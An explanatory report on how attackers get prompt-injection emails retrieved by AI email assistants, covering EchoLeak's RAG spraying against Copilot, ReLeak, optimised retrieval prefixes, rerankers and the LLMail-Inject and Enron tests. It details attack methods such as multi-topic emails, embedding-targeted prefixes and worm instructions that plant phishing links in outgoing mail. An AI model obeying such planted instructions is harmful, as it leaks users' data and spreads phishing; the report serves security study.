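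OpenAI advises users against broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because giving an agent that much freedom makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence it. A specific request may also keep the planted email out of the context, since the email then has to match a topic as well as arrive at the right time.

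## What was EchoLeak's "RAG spraying", and how well did it work?

An outside attacker rarely knows what the user will ask the assistant about. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, tried to get around this in EchoLeak, its attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team wrote one email that covered many subjects, a technique it called RAG spraying.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the two companies disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software flaws. Neither company knew of any real attack that had used it.

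Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. She does have to use Copilot, which Reddy and Gujral assume she does at least occasionally. They give two sample requests, "Summarize my recent emails" and "Find information about project X". Only the second requires the email to match a subject, so the victim's choice of question matters. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, says the attack doesn't rely on specific user behaviour, but that is true of clicks and not of what she asks.

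### One email, one point

Ravia assumes for simplicity that Copilot runs a semantic search over a vector database of embeddings, though he says this may or may not be how it works. Each embedding is like a point in space. A short email occupies a single point, and only questions that fall near that point will retrieve it. An attacker could study the target and guess what she is likely to ask, but Ravia says, without giving a figure, that this has a relatively poor retrieval rate.

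Alternatively, the attacker can occupy many points by sending many emails on different subjects, or one very long email that the search software cuts into chunks. Aim Labs chose the long email. Ravia doesn't explain why, but each option has a drawback. A recipient or spam filter is more likely to notice thirty emails from a stranger than one long one. But a filter that catches the long email removes all its chunks at once, and the attacker has to rely on the software to cut it up in a helpful way.

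Ravia's ideal is to spread the malicious content as evenly and densely as possible across the whole space, but no number of emails would cover a noticeable part of it. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an embedding model that Aim Labs used in a side experiment, produces 1,536 numbers per text. If questions pointed in random directions in that space, fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to a given chunk. Spraying can work only because real questions fall in a tiny part of the space, since employees ask about things like leave, expenses and meetings. The attacker needs a fair idea of the subjects, but not the exact question.

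### Moving a text by changing its characters

The side experiment tested a way to spread copies of the same instructions across the embedding space without writing about different subjects. Ravia theorized that small random changes, such as extra characters or symbols in place of similar-looking letters, would leave a text understandable to the language model that answers the question but could shift its embedding considerably. An attacker could then put many altered copies in one email, each with a different embedding.

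Aim Labs compared a text with an altered copy of itself using text-embedding-ada-002 and found cosine similarities as low as 0.7, where an unaltered copy would score 1. Ravia reports that two phrases with little in common, "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science", score higher than 0.7 under the same model. A cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts score under the model that produced it.

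The shift probably happens because language software first splits text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) explain in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* how one unexpected character inside a word can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. They discuss spam filters, but embedding models also split text into tokens first.

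Aim Labs didn't use this method in EchoLeak because Microsoft hasn't disclosed which embedding model Copilot uses. Without knowing the model, the researchers couldn't calculate each altered copy's position in the embedding space, so they couldn't choose a set of copies that covered the space well.

Even with that knowledge, the method might not have worked as well as they hoped. A similarity of 0.7 means that an altered copy has moved away from the original, but not necessarily towards anything a user might ask. It could easily land among other garbled texts, where no real question falls. Ravia also gives only the lowest similarity and doesn't say how many texts the team tried or what the average was. Altered words would also fail to match in the keyword part of Copilot's index. A more direct option for attackers who can run the embedding model themselves is to have a computer search for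 wording that lands close to an expected question.

### The email that Aim Labs used

The team settled on a simpler method. Its email has several sections, each opening with a line that offers a full guide to a workplace topic. The examples in Ravia's account are onboarding new employees, common personnel questions and leaves of absence. The same attack instructions follow every opening line, because the model may see only one chunk of the email, and a chunk without them would not help the attacker.

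The employee who asks about parental leave could retrieve the section on leaves of absence, although the attacker knows nothing about her or her question. This format also depends less on how Copilot searches than the altered copies would have. The opening lines contain ordinary words that a user may well type, such as "leave", so they can help in a keyword search as well as a semantic one. They also indicate that an answer follows, which might lead a reranker to score the section higher.

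Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about "various topics" and concludes that the format increased the retrieval rate. The demonstration is good evidence that a widely used commercial assistant would fetch an outsider's email in response to a question about a subject, but little evidence of how often this would happen. Ravia doesn't state how many questions the team asked, how it chose them, how many failed to retrieve the email or how much genuine mail was in the mailbox. If the questions were all about topics listed in the email, even a 100% retrieval rate would reveal little about how often employees' real questions would retrieve it.

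Ravia also gives no measurements comparing the sprayed email with one on a single topic, though the sprayed email plausibly did better. A suitable test would put the two emails in separate copies of a realistic mailbox and ask the assistant the same few hundred typical questions with each copy. The researchers behind Morris II, an experimental worm that spreads through AI email assistants, took broadly similar measurements, but on a system they had built themselves.

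### How many questions could one email cover?

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of what spraying could achieve. Suppose an email yields 30 chunks, and each chunk would be retrieved for 1% of the questions that users ask. If no two chunks match the same question, the email covers 30 × 1% = 30% of questions. If the overlaps are random, the chance that a given question misses all 30 chunks is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so the email covers 26%. In general, n chunks that each match a share p of questions cover

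coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chunks, each matching 1% of questions | Coverage with no overlap | Coverage with random overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |

Both the 30 and the 1% are invented, so the result is no more reliable than they are. If all 30 chunks match the same questions, the email covers only 1% of questions, the same as a single chunk. The email's topics also limit its coverage. If only 5% of employees' questions to Copilot are about personnel matters, an email about nothing else can't cover much more than 5% of questions, however many sections it has.

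Genuine material reduces the coverage further, because a chunk on the right subject still has to rank in the top k. Suppose each chunk is on the right subject for 1% of questions, but better matches keep it out of the top k three times in four. Each chunk then covers 0.25% of questions, and with random overlap the 30 chunks together cover 7.2%. Ravia notes that, besides email, Copilot draws on the organisation's files, its internal SharePoint sites and the user's Teams chats, so a chunk about parental leave may have to outrank the personnel department's own policy page. Companies often have official documents on the topics that a stranger can most easily guess. A small firm with few written policies might be an easier target in this respect.

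The instructions are another handicap, because they take up space in every chunk and have little to do with its topic. As a rough model, treat the chunk's embedding as a mixture of a topic vector with weight w and an instruction vector with weight 1 − w. Both have length 1, the two are at right angles, and the question matches the topic perfectly. Then

similarity of chunk to question = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

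Two chunks about unrelated topics resemble each other only because they share the instructions, and their similarity is

similarity of chunk to chunk = (1 − w)² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight of the topic (w) | Similarity to a perfectly matching question | Similarity between chunks on unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

When the topic dominates, the chunks are widely scattered and each is close to its own questions. If the instructions dominate instead, the chunks bunch together far from every question, so writing 30 of them gains the attacker little. Real embedding models don't simply average the parts of a text, and EchoLeak's instructions were worded like a request to a colleague, so they may have blended with workplace topics better than this simplified model implies. Dilution didn't stop Copilot from retrieving the email in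 Aim Labs' own tests, but it could still matter in a mailbox where other emails match the user's question more closely.

The way the software handles long messages matters too:

- If it makes one embedding for a whole email, the 30 topics merge into a single blurred point, and the attacker would have to send separate emails.
- If its chunks are large, each may contain several sections, which gives fewer points and vaguer ones. If they are small, a cut may separate an opening line from its instructions.
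- If it indexes only the beginning of a long message, the later sections are never searchable. With ten chunks indexed out of 30, random overlap gives 9.6% coverage instead of 26%.

Limiting the results to one chunk per email would hinder the attacker less, because one chunk is enough to deliver the instructions. The limit would mainly stop the email from crowding out genuine results.

Low coverage can still be dangerous, because the attacker gets more than one chance. At 7.2% per question, ten independent questions give a 53% chance of retrieving the email at least once. If the attacker sends it to 50 employees and each asks one question, the chance of at least one retrieval is about 98%. These figures are too high if one person's questions tend to concern the same few subjects, or if the same policy page ranks above the planted email in every employee's results. In a search that ignores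 dates, a sprayed email can match a question for as long as it stays in the index, while an email retrieved only for being recent loses its chance after a few hours.

### ReLeak, a year and a half later

Cato Networks, another security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato told Microsoft about the attacks between 29 July and 20 August, and that Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

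All three attacks start with an email that contains hidden instructions and doesn't need to be read. Published accounts differ slightly on how the email gets into Copilot's context. According to Faisal, Copilot brings it in the next time the user asks "an ordinary work question", which suggests that almost any question would do. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, says the attacker has to wait until Copilot retrieves the email while handling an ordinary request. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) says more specifically that the request must lead Copilot to look for information in that email.

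If any work question were enough to retrieve the email, the retrieval rate would be close to 100%. If the question has to lead Copilot to the email, the rate depends on the email's subject, the user's habits and the competing material, as it did for EchoLeak. Nexo Causal's version fits better with how searches work. None of the three accounts gives a retrieval rate, the emails' subjects, the range of topics they covered or the number of requests the researchers tried.

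Cato could probably have measured the retrieval rate with little effort. Antipov reports that the team used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. Agents like these could also put hundreds of varied questions to Copilot and count how often the planted email was retrieved.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether Copilot can find an outsider's email that the user has never opened. Judging by ReLeak, it could in 2026, although the accounts don't say which of Copilot's search methods found the email. The attacks also show that Microsoft's May 2025 fix for EchoLeak hadn't stopped Copilot from retrieving such emails. As Faisal describes them, the three newer fixes concern the routes by which data left the company, so an outsider's email can presumably still enter Copilot's context unless an administrator has blocked external mail.

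### Have real attackers copied the technique?

The public evidence from 2026 doesn't show attackers stuffing emails with topics to get them retrieved. But that evidence is limited, and it comes from searches for other things.

In the largest search, Microsoft's security researchers looked for emails that hide instructions to an AI in Unicode tag characters, which most programs don't display but a language model can read. They counted about 21,000 matching messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Volume stayed high for about three months, peaking at 2.37 million messages in a day, and about 96% of the flagged messages came from senders with finance-themed names. When the researchers examined a sample, they found that the senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise the words. None of the sampled messages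 contained instructions to an AI.

This trick would tend to make an email harder for an AI assistant to retrieve. Unless the assistant's software removes the invisible characters first, a keyword search for "funding" would miss the altered word, and its embedding might also shift. A sender who wants a search to find the email needs to use clear, ordinary words for the topic.

Microsoft's search was also poorly suited to finding sprayed emails, because it looked for one way of hiding text. It would have missed an email like EchoLeak's, with visible topics and instructions. The absence of such emails from Microsoft's findings is therefore weak evidence that nobody sends them.

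The security company Barracuda found emails that contained instructions for AI assistants. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) describes a campaign, made public on 7 October, in which each message targeted both the recipient and the assistant. The recipient got a password-protected attachment, and the hidden text was meant to make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda listed four common ways of hiding such text, including invisible formatting and zero-width characters. Mascellino doesn't mention any attempt to cover many topics, and Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

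These attackers had little reason to spray, because they were targeting assistants that summarise the inbox, which read a new message whatever its subject. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details.

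## How closely can an email be matched to one expected question?

A sender can guess one question that the victim is likely to ask and write an email that ranks highly for it. Aim Labs thought this would have a relatively poor retrieval rate, so it covered many subjects instead. Later experiments show that the rate can be close to 100%, but only if the sender has guessed the question and knows which embedding model the assistant uses, and a stranger may know neither.

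### The score to beat

In a semantic search that passes on the k best items, a planted email p gets into the context for a question q if

sim(q, p) > s_k

where s_k is the similarity between the question and the k-th best genuine item. In the toy mailbox, the genuine emails score 0.96, 0.94, 0.35, 0.28 and 0 for the question about parental leave. An assistant that reads one email sets a threshold of 0.96, and one that reads two sets it at 0.94. With three, the threshold falls to 0.35, because the mailbox has only two genuine emails on the subject. The planted email's 0.80 is too low for the first two assistants and far more than it needs for the third.

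The sender can't see the threshold, which depends on other people's emails, so the best available strategy is to make the planted email's score as high as possible. As with spraying, the hidden instructions lower that score. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a set of instructions alone had a similarity of about −0.1 to the question. With a short prefix in front, the same kind of text reached up to 0.76.

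### Earlier attacks on search systems

Corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds passages to a collection so that a search will return them, is older than AI email assistants. In work by Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), the added passages could rank highly for many questions at once, according to *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026).

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) targets particular questions and aims to change the model's answer as well as the search results. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes each planted text in this attack as having two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to mislead the model. In the simplest version, the retrieval part is the expected question, copied word for word.

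Chang and colleagues repeated this attack with one planted text per question and an older embedding model, Contriever. The text reached the top five for 97% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection. Without the copied question, the false information alone still reached the top five for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA. Text about the subject may therefore need no special preparation, but a planted email is only partly about it.

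### Tests on 11 search collections

In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues used 11 public collections from BEIR, a standard set of search tests covering subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. They took 100 questions from each collection. For each question, they added one planted text and checked whether the search returned it among the top five results. The planted text was an instruction to the model to give a fixed answer to any question, so it shared no subject with the questions.

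Without a prefix, the search never returned the planted text in any of the 11 collections. Copying the question into the prefix helped much more in some collections than in others. It worked for only about 20% of questions on ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments. This may be because the questions are themselves whole arguments, averaging 193 words. Chang and colleagues compared methods at equal prefix lengths, so the prefix probably contained only the opening of each argument.

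One method searches for a better prefix by trial and error. A program puts many random strings of words in front of the instructions and uses the embedding model to measure how close each version is to the question. It keeps the best versions, makes the words in them more likely in the next batch, and repeats. This is a black-box search, meaning that the attacker needs only the embeddings the model returns, not access to its internal workings. Finding the best prefix is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, but an attacker only needs a prefix that is good enough.

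The table shows how often the planted text reached the top five for seven of the collections, in order of size.

| Collection | Documents (millions) | 3-token prefix | 5-token prefix | 10-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | under 0.1 | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| FiQA (finance) | under 0.1 | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | under 0.1 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | 0.17 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
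| Natural Questions (general) | 2.7 | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 5.4 | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 8.8 | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 11 | | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

With the longest of these prefixes, the planted text often came first. Its average reciprocal rank was 0.78, on a scale where first place counts 1, second place 1/2 and anything outside the top five 0. The text must therefore have come first for at least 56% of questions, so even an assistant that reads only the top one or two emails would have retrieved it most of the time.

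The search cost Chang and colleagues about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's embedding model, and at most $0.76 with the most expensive model they tried. The one example prefix they print is a jumble of words and punctuation, and much of its vocabulary comes from the question. A person who opened such an email would probably find it odd, but the assistant may retrieve the email before anyone opens it.

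### Competition from genuine documents

Collection size doesn't explain the differences in the table. The attack almost always worked on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and failed for more than a fifth of questions on the much smaller ArguAna. The ranking condition predicts this, because adding a million documents about other subjects doesn't change the k-th best score.

Chang and colleagues measured the competition as the similarity between each question and its fifth-closest genuine document. On NFCorpus, where the attack always worked, the average was about 0.64. On MS MARCO, it was about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. These numbers all come from the same embedding model and can't be compared with another model's.

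The number of messages in a mailbox on the subject therefore matters more than the total. If an assistant passes on five emails and the employee has only two about parental leave, the other three places can go to any emails that match the question better than her unrelated mail. The personnel manager has hundreds of messages about parental leave, which probably fill all five places.

Raising k helps the assistant find the right answer but also lowers the similarity score a planted email needs to be retrieved. That score drops most where the genuine emails on the subject run out, as between second and third place in the toy mailbox.

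### When the sender doesn't know the embedding model

In the tests so far, the attacker built each prefix with the same embedding model that the search used. Chang and colleagues tried this with eight models on the finance collection, FiQA. The models ranged from about 110 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and some were commercial products. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all of them, so larger and newer models were no safer in this test.

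Prefixes worked less reliably against models other than the one used to build them. Those built with Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model succeeded for only 10% of questions against OpenAI's model, although prefixes from Qwen models worked well against other Qwen models. Prefixes built with OpenAI's model worked best across models, succeeding for an average of 74% of questions across the eight models and for more than 60% on each except Contriever. The average appears to include OpenAI's own model, but excluding it would make little difference.

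A sender who doesn't know which embedding model the assistant uses could therefore achieve anywhere from a small fraction to most of the rate possible when the model is known. All of these figures come from one collection. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs some knowledge of the target model or a good guess.

A case study in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also suggests that this knowledge matters. It used a collection of 156,777 technical documents from a network security company. Planted texts prepared for general security material, with a different embedding model, never appeared in the results. Texts prepared with the company's actual embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios, though three is a very small sample. The unsuccessful texts also differed from the collection in style and vocabulary, so the study doesn't show how much of the failure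 was due to the embedding model.

Embedding models may differ in how easily they can be fooled. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports substantial variation between models, even when the attacker had full access to them. Its attack was harder than matching one known question, since each planted text had to rank highly for questions the attacker hadn't seen. A model that holds up fairly well against that attack could still be easy to fool when the attacker knows the question.

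The position of the prefix can matter too. Most models still retrieved the text for more than half the questions when the prefix was moved away from the beginning. With OpenAI's model, the rate fell from 80% to nearly zero when the prefix started 20 tokens later. An email assistant's software might put the sender's name, the date and the subject line ahead of the body before it computes the embedding. A sender who hadn't allowed for this could lose much of the prefix's benefit.

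### Keyword matching and reranking

Chang and colleagues tested their attack only against semantic search, and they acknowledge that hybrid search or a reranker could weaken it. Many assistants may use one or both.

Hybrid search could be an obstacle for the attacker because of how the rank-fusion formula from the toy mailbox combines the two lists. A planted email that ranks first by similarity but doesn't appear in the keyword results scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A genuine email that ranks in the same place r on both lists scores 2 / (60 + r), which is higher for every r up to 61. Five genuine emails that rank only moderately well on both lists are enough to keep the planted one out of the top five. An email with a prefix chosen purely for its embedding could therefore miss the top five if the prefix shares few words with the question.

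Copying the question avoids this problem, because the copy matches both the words and the meaning. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 623 questions from two BEIR collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus. Each planted text contained the full question followed by unrelated injected instructions. With one planted text per question, hybrid search returned it in the top ten for 100% of SciFact questions and 89% of NFCorpus questions.

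The semantic half of this hybrid was latent semantic analysis, a much older technique than the embedding models in current products. Sung and colleagues also tested a modern embedding model, but on its own and with five planted texts per question. At least one of the five reached the top ten for 100% of questions on SciFact and 98.8% on NFCorpus. A hybrid with a modern semantic half would probably also return such texts, but neither study showed this. Sung and colleagues also didn't test prefixes like those Chang and colleagues built.

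A reranker is a more serious obstacle. Yang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three collections and planted five texts per question. An initial search picked 100 candidates, and a reranker chose five of them for the model. The table gives the share of those five places that planted texts took on Natural Questions, with and without the reranker.

| Type of planted text | Without reranker | With reranker |
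|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions to the model | 75.6% | 0.1% |
| PoisonedRAG, with the question copied | 91.4% | 23.7% |
| False answer written to suit rerankers | 97.4% | 55.9% |
| The same, adjusted with access to the reranker | 96.2% | 84.2% |

The explicit instructions most resemble a planted email, and the reranker removed almost all of them. It kept texts that read like focused, confident answers much more often. For the last row, Yang and colleagues also changed about 1% of the characters, using the reranker's internal workings to choose the changes. Most of the gain from these changes depended on knowing the reranker. Texts adjusted for a different reranker took 57.2% of the places, barely more than the 55.9% for unadjusted texts.

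An ordinary reranker might be less effective than these results suggest. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 further examples from the same kind of material. They also added the target question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage of a text that already contains the question. Mail providers haven't said whether they do anything similar.

However, the most successful texts were easier to match to a question than a planted email would be. They contained only a false answer, and every sentence could support it. An email also has to carry instructions, which make it less focused. None of these studies tested instructions inside a text written to score well with a reranker, so the rate for a carefully written planted email could be anywhere between the rates in the first row and the last two.

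### How exact does the guess have to be?

Chang and colleagues built each prefix in their main experiments for the exact wording of one question. But the sender doesn't need to know exactly how an employee will ask about parental leave. When the researchers reworded the questions in their tests of defences, the retrieval rate fell by less than 10% in most collections.

A sender can also aim between several likely wordings. Suppose ten versions of a question all have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one another. A text that matches one version perfectly scores 1 for that version and 0.8 for the rest. A text placed at the average of the ten scores

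√((1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10) = 0.91

for each of them, and 0.88 for an eleventh version that is equally similar to the others. If the threshold is 0.85, the first text gets in for one wording and the second for all eleven. In practice, the instructions would keep a planted email from matching any of these points perfectly.

*TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of text optimisation, includes an experiment in which the researchers built ten passages to match the average of a group of target questions and added them to MS MARCO. The attack succeeded in 72% to 76% of cases against one open embedding model and one of OpenAI's. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the attacker optimises each passage for several versions of a question at once.

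An attacker who knows only a few useful words from the expected question can still get a planted text retrieved. Sung and colleagues separately analyzed 162 long questions from SciFact, each with at least eight useful words. They gave the attacker only a random selection of these words and planted five texts per question. Hybrid search returned a planted text for 39.5% of questions when the attacker had two words, about a fifth of the total, and for 89.5% when the attacker had four. Shorter questions offer less protection because they may contain only two useful words.

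### How predictable are workplace questions?

Workplace questions fall into familiar subjects, at least when employees consult the personnel department. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied an older search tool and a newer system that could write answers with AI, both used to find personnel information at a technology company with more than 300,000 employees. In a survey of 25 employees, 14 said the handbook or personnel policies were among their most frequent topics in the newer system. Ten chose annual leave, seven pay slips and four maternity or paternity leave.

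The survey probably makes the topics look more predictable than they are, because respondents chose from the researchers' list. It also counts people, not searches. The company's search logs are better evidence on wording. Employees' queries were typically one or two words long in both systems, and hardly any longer in the system with AI. A sender who has guessed the topic of a two-word query has probably guessed most of its words too.

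In the logs, common searches also varied by country, so a good guess in one office may be a poor one in another. Employees in the Netherlands mostly searched for policies and processes, those in Saudi Arabia for letters and salary certificates, and those in Pakistan for travel claims. Ali and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect local procedures or the available content, and the sample from Pakistan had only 27 queries in the newer system.

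*Searching Personal Collections* (Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2017 study of about two million Outlook searches by 711,000 users in one week. Most users were looking for a particular message they knew they had. In a smaller study of 36 people, about 95% of email search tasks were attempts to find a known message or a specific piece of information. Such searches depend on details from the user's own correspondence, such as a colleague's name or a project title. A stranger would find these much harder to guess than an interest in annual leave.

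Both studies predate AI email assistants, which may encourage broader questions. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Writing was the most common use. Requests for information were still common, but their share was falling relative to work on content and communication. Microsoft's summary doesn't separate questions about email from other requests.

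A user's past queries are a better guide to their next question than general knowledge of office life. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that 31% of a user's queries to language models resembled at least one earlier query by the same person. The Outlook study also found that users often repeated their searches. A colleague, or an attacker who has already read some of the victim's correspondence, could use this repetition to predict a question, but an outsider who knows only where the victim works could not.

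An email's retrieval rate for the question it targets can therefore be much higher than its rate across all requests. If a planted email enters the context for 94% of questions about parental leave, but only 1% of requests are about parental leave, its overall retrieval rate is 0.94 × 0.01, or about 0.9%, as long as it matches nothing else. Most employees may not ask about parental leave all year, while someone expecting a child may ask several times in a month. An attacker who knows which employee that is has a much better chance than 0.9% per request of getting the email retrieved.

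## How often is a planted email retrieved in tests on mailboxes?

The near-perfect retrieval rates in the previous section come from collections of web pages, medical papers and similar documents. In a mailbox, by contrast, most messages concern one person's work, so a question about that work may have dozens of genuine matches. An agent may also reword the question before it searches.

Two studies measured how often planted emails were retrieved from a mailbox and also recorded what the assistant did next. In both, the search retrieved most of the planted emails. But the attacker knew the subject of the question in both studies, and neither mailbox is known to have been large.

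### The LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject, the public contest described earlier, ran in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) gives "please summarize the last emails about project X" as an example of a user's request to the assistant. On two of the contest's four levels, the contestant's email always went to the model. On the other two, the software searched the mailbox by topic and passed on the ten best matches, so the contestant's email reached the model only if it was among them.

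Abdelnabi and colleagues report about 371,000 submissions in the first phase. About 362,000 reached the model and about 3,000 succeeded, which gives

retrieval rate = 362 / 371 = 97.6%

success once read = 3 / 362 = 0.83%

end-to-end success = 3 / 371 = 0.81%

If every submission had reached the model and the same share had then succeeded, end-to-end success would have risen only from 0.81% to 0.83%. Nearly all the failures happened after the search, at the defences or the model.

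The 97.6% rate overstates how often the search retrieved the planted email, because it includes two levels where every email went to the model. The roughly 9,000 misses must all have come from the other two levels. The retrieval rate there depends on how many of the submissions those levels received.

| Share of all submissions made on the searched levels | Retrieval rate on those levels |
|---|---|
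| 50% | 95% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 76% |

Even if only a tenth of the submissions went to the searched levels, the search let through about three emails in four.

One reason is that contestants knew the topic. Someone who knows that the user will ask about project X can write an email about project X, which a topic search is designed to find. A stranger writing to a real company would first have to guess that the project existed.

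The planted email probably had little competition in the mailbox too. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention several synthetic emails but don't give the mailbox's size. If it held nine or fewer genuine emails, a search with a k of 10 would retrieve any planted email, whatever its text. Some submissions weren't retrieved, so there were presumably at least ten genuine emails, unless the search also required a minimum similarity. But if only four or five of those were about the project, the planted email only had to rank above emails on other subjects to be among the ten retrieved.

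Contestants could also try again after a failure, and counting submissions gives more weight to those who tried often. Suppose a contestant's first five emails are not retrieved, her sixth is, and she then submits 94 variations on the sixth that are also retrieved. Her retrieval rate is 95%, although her first attempt failed. A real attacker usually would not find out whether the assistant had retrieved an email, so they would not know which version to build on.

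Comparing how many teams succeeded on the searched and always-read levels wouldn't isolate the effect of retrieval. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the scenarios differed in more than whether the assistant retrieved the attacker's email by default. A team could do worse on a searched level because its email missed the top ten, or because the model handled that level's request differently. To separate these causes, the organisers would have had to run the same emails and request with and without the search.

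### One Enron employee's mailbox

For the Enron test mentioned earlier, Chang and colleagues chose an employee with more than 50 sent and received emails and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write frequently asked questions based on that history. They kept the top ten, which are all about checking and correcting energy trades, such as how the company confirms deals with brokers or how many trades need the other party's name corrected.

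The researchers planted one email for each question. The assistant searched the mailbox by comparing embeddings, and the planted email counted as retrieved if it was among the top five results. The assistant ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. The models' age matters more for what the assistant did with the email than for whether the search found it, because a separate embedding model ranked the messages.

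Some of the planted emails contained instructions for the assistant to give a fixed answer, email all the user's contacts or run a program. Others contained instructions to put a phishing link and a copy of the malicious text into outgoing mail, as a worm would. The researchers also tried the program-running attack on a team of agents that divided the work.

Each email came in three versions. One began with a copy of the expected question, one with a ten-token prefix optimised by computer to match the question, and one with both. With the prefix, alone or together with the question, the search retrieved the email in at least 98% of trials for every goal and both models. The copied question alone did as well for every goal except the worm, where the email reached the top five in 56% of trials with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini.

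These rates are less certain than they look, because they rest on ten questions. Repeating a question five times adds little information about other questions. If a search retrieves the planted email for all ten of a random sample of questions, the true rate for questions of that kind could still be as low as 74%, since

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a result with a 5% chance of occurring is about the least likely that researchers usually accept. And these ten weren't a random sample of what employees ask. They came from one person's correspondence about one part of the business.

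The comparison also lacks an email without any preparation. Chang and colleagues found that instructions without a prefix never reached the top five in the search collections, but they report no equivalent result for Enron. It is therefore unclear how much the preparation contributed to the 98% to 100%. A mailbox with few messages on a subject might sometimes return even a carelessly written email.

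### When the assistant rewords the question

The worm emails did worse partly because the agent wrote its own search queries instead of using the user's question. Chang and colleagues give logs from several tasks in which the user asked how many deal discrepancies occurred each day and which types were most common. The agent's queries in three of these tasks were "deal discrepancies report", "deal discrepancies" and "deal discrepancies daily report". An email that began with the full question matched each of these queries less closely than it would have matched the question.

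The rewording affected every task, though, and copying the question still worked for the others. The worm emails differed in that their instructions matched the questions poorly to begin with. The average cosine similarity between query and email was 0.70 for the worm, compared with 0.73 for the emails that told a single agent to run a program. The search retrieved the single-agent emails every time, but the worm emails only 56% to 63% of the time. In this mailbox, a difference of 0.03 was apparently enough to put many of the worm emails below the threshold.

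The optimised prefix raised the worm emails' average similarity to 0.77, and the search then retrieved all of them. Chang and colleagues had built the prefix using only the question, without the rest of the user's request or the agent's rewording. It probably still worked because the agent's short queries kept the most distinctive words, "deal discrepancies", which are most of what a sender would need to guess.

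Another model may reword the question differently. With the copied question, the worm emails had a retrieval rate of 56% under one model and 63% under the other, although the mailbox, the questions and the planted emails were the same. The seven-point gap could be chance in a test this small. But since replacing the model that writes the queries may change the retrieval rate even when the search engine stays the same, a measured rate applies to the whole assistant, including that model.

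### Do the two factors multiply?

The Enron results allow a numerical check of the formula that multiplies the retrieval rate by success once read. Chang and colleagues ran an always-read condition with the bare instructions, without a prefix or copied question. In that condition, a phishing link ended up in the outgoing email in 77% of trials with GPT-4o and 87% with GPT-4o-mini. Multiplying these by the retrieval rates for the copied question gives

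GPT-4o: 0.56 × 0.77 = 0.43, against 0.38 observed

GPT-4o-mini: 0.63 × 0.87 = 0.55, against 0.51 observed

Both predictions are too high by about two trials in 50, which could easily be chance. The results imply that when the email was in its context, the assistant carried out the instruction in 0.38 / 0.56 = 68% of cases with GPT-4o and 0.51 / 0.63 = 81% with GPT-4o-mini, a little below the 77% and 87% for the bare instructions.

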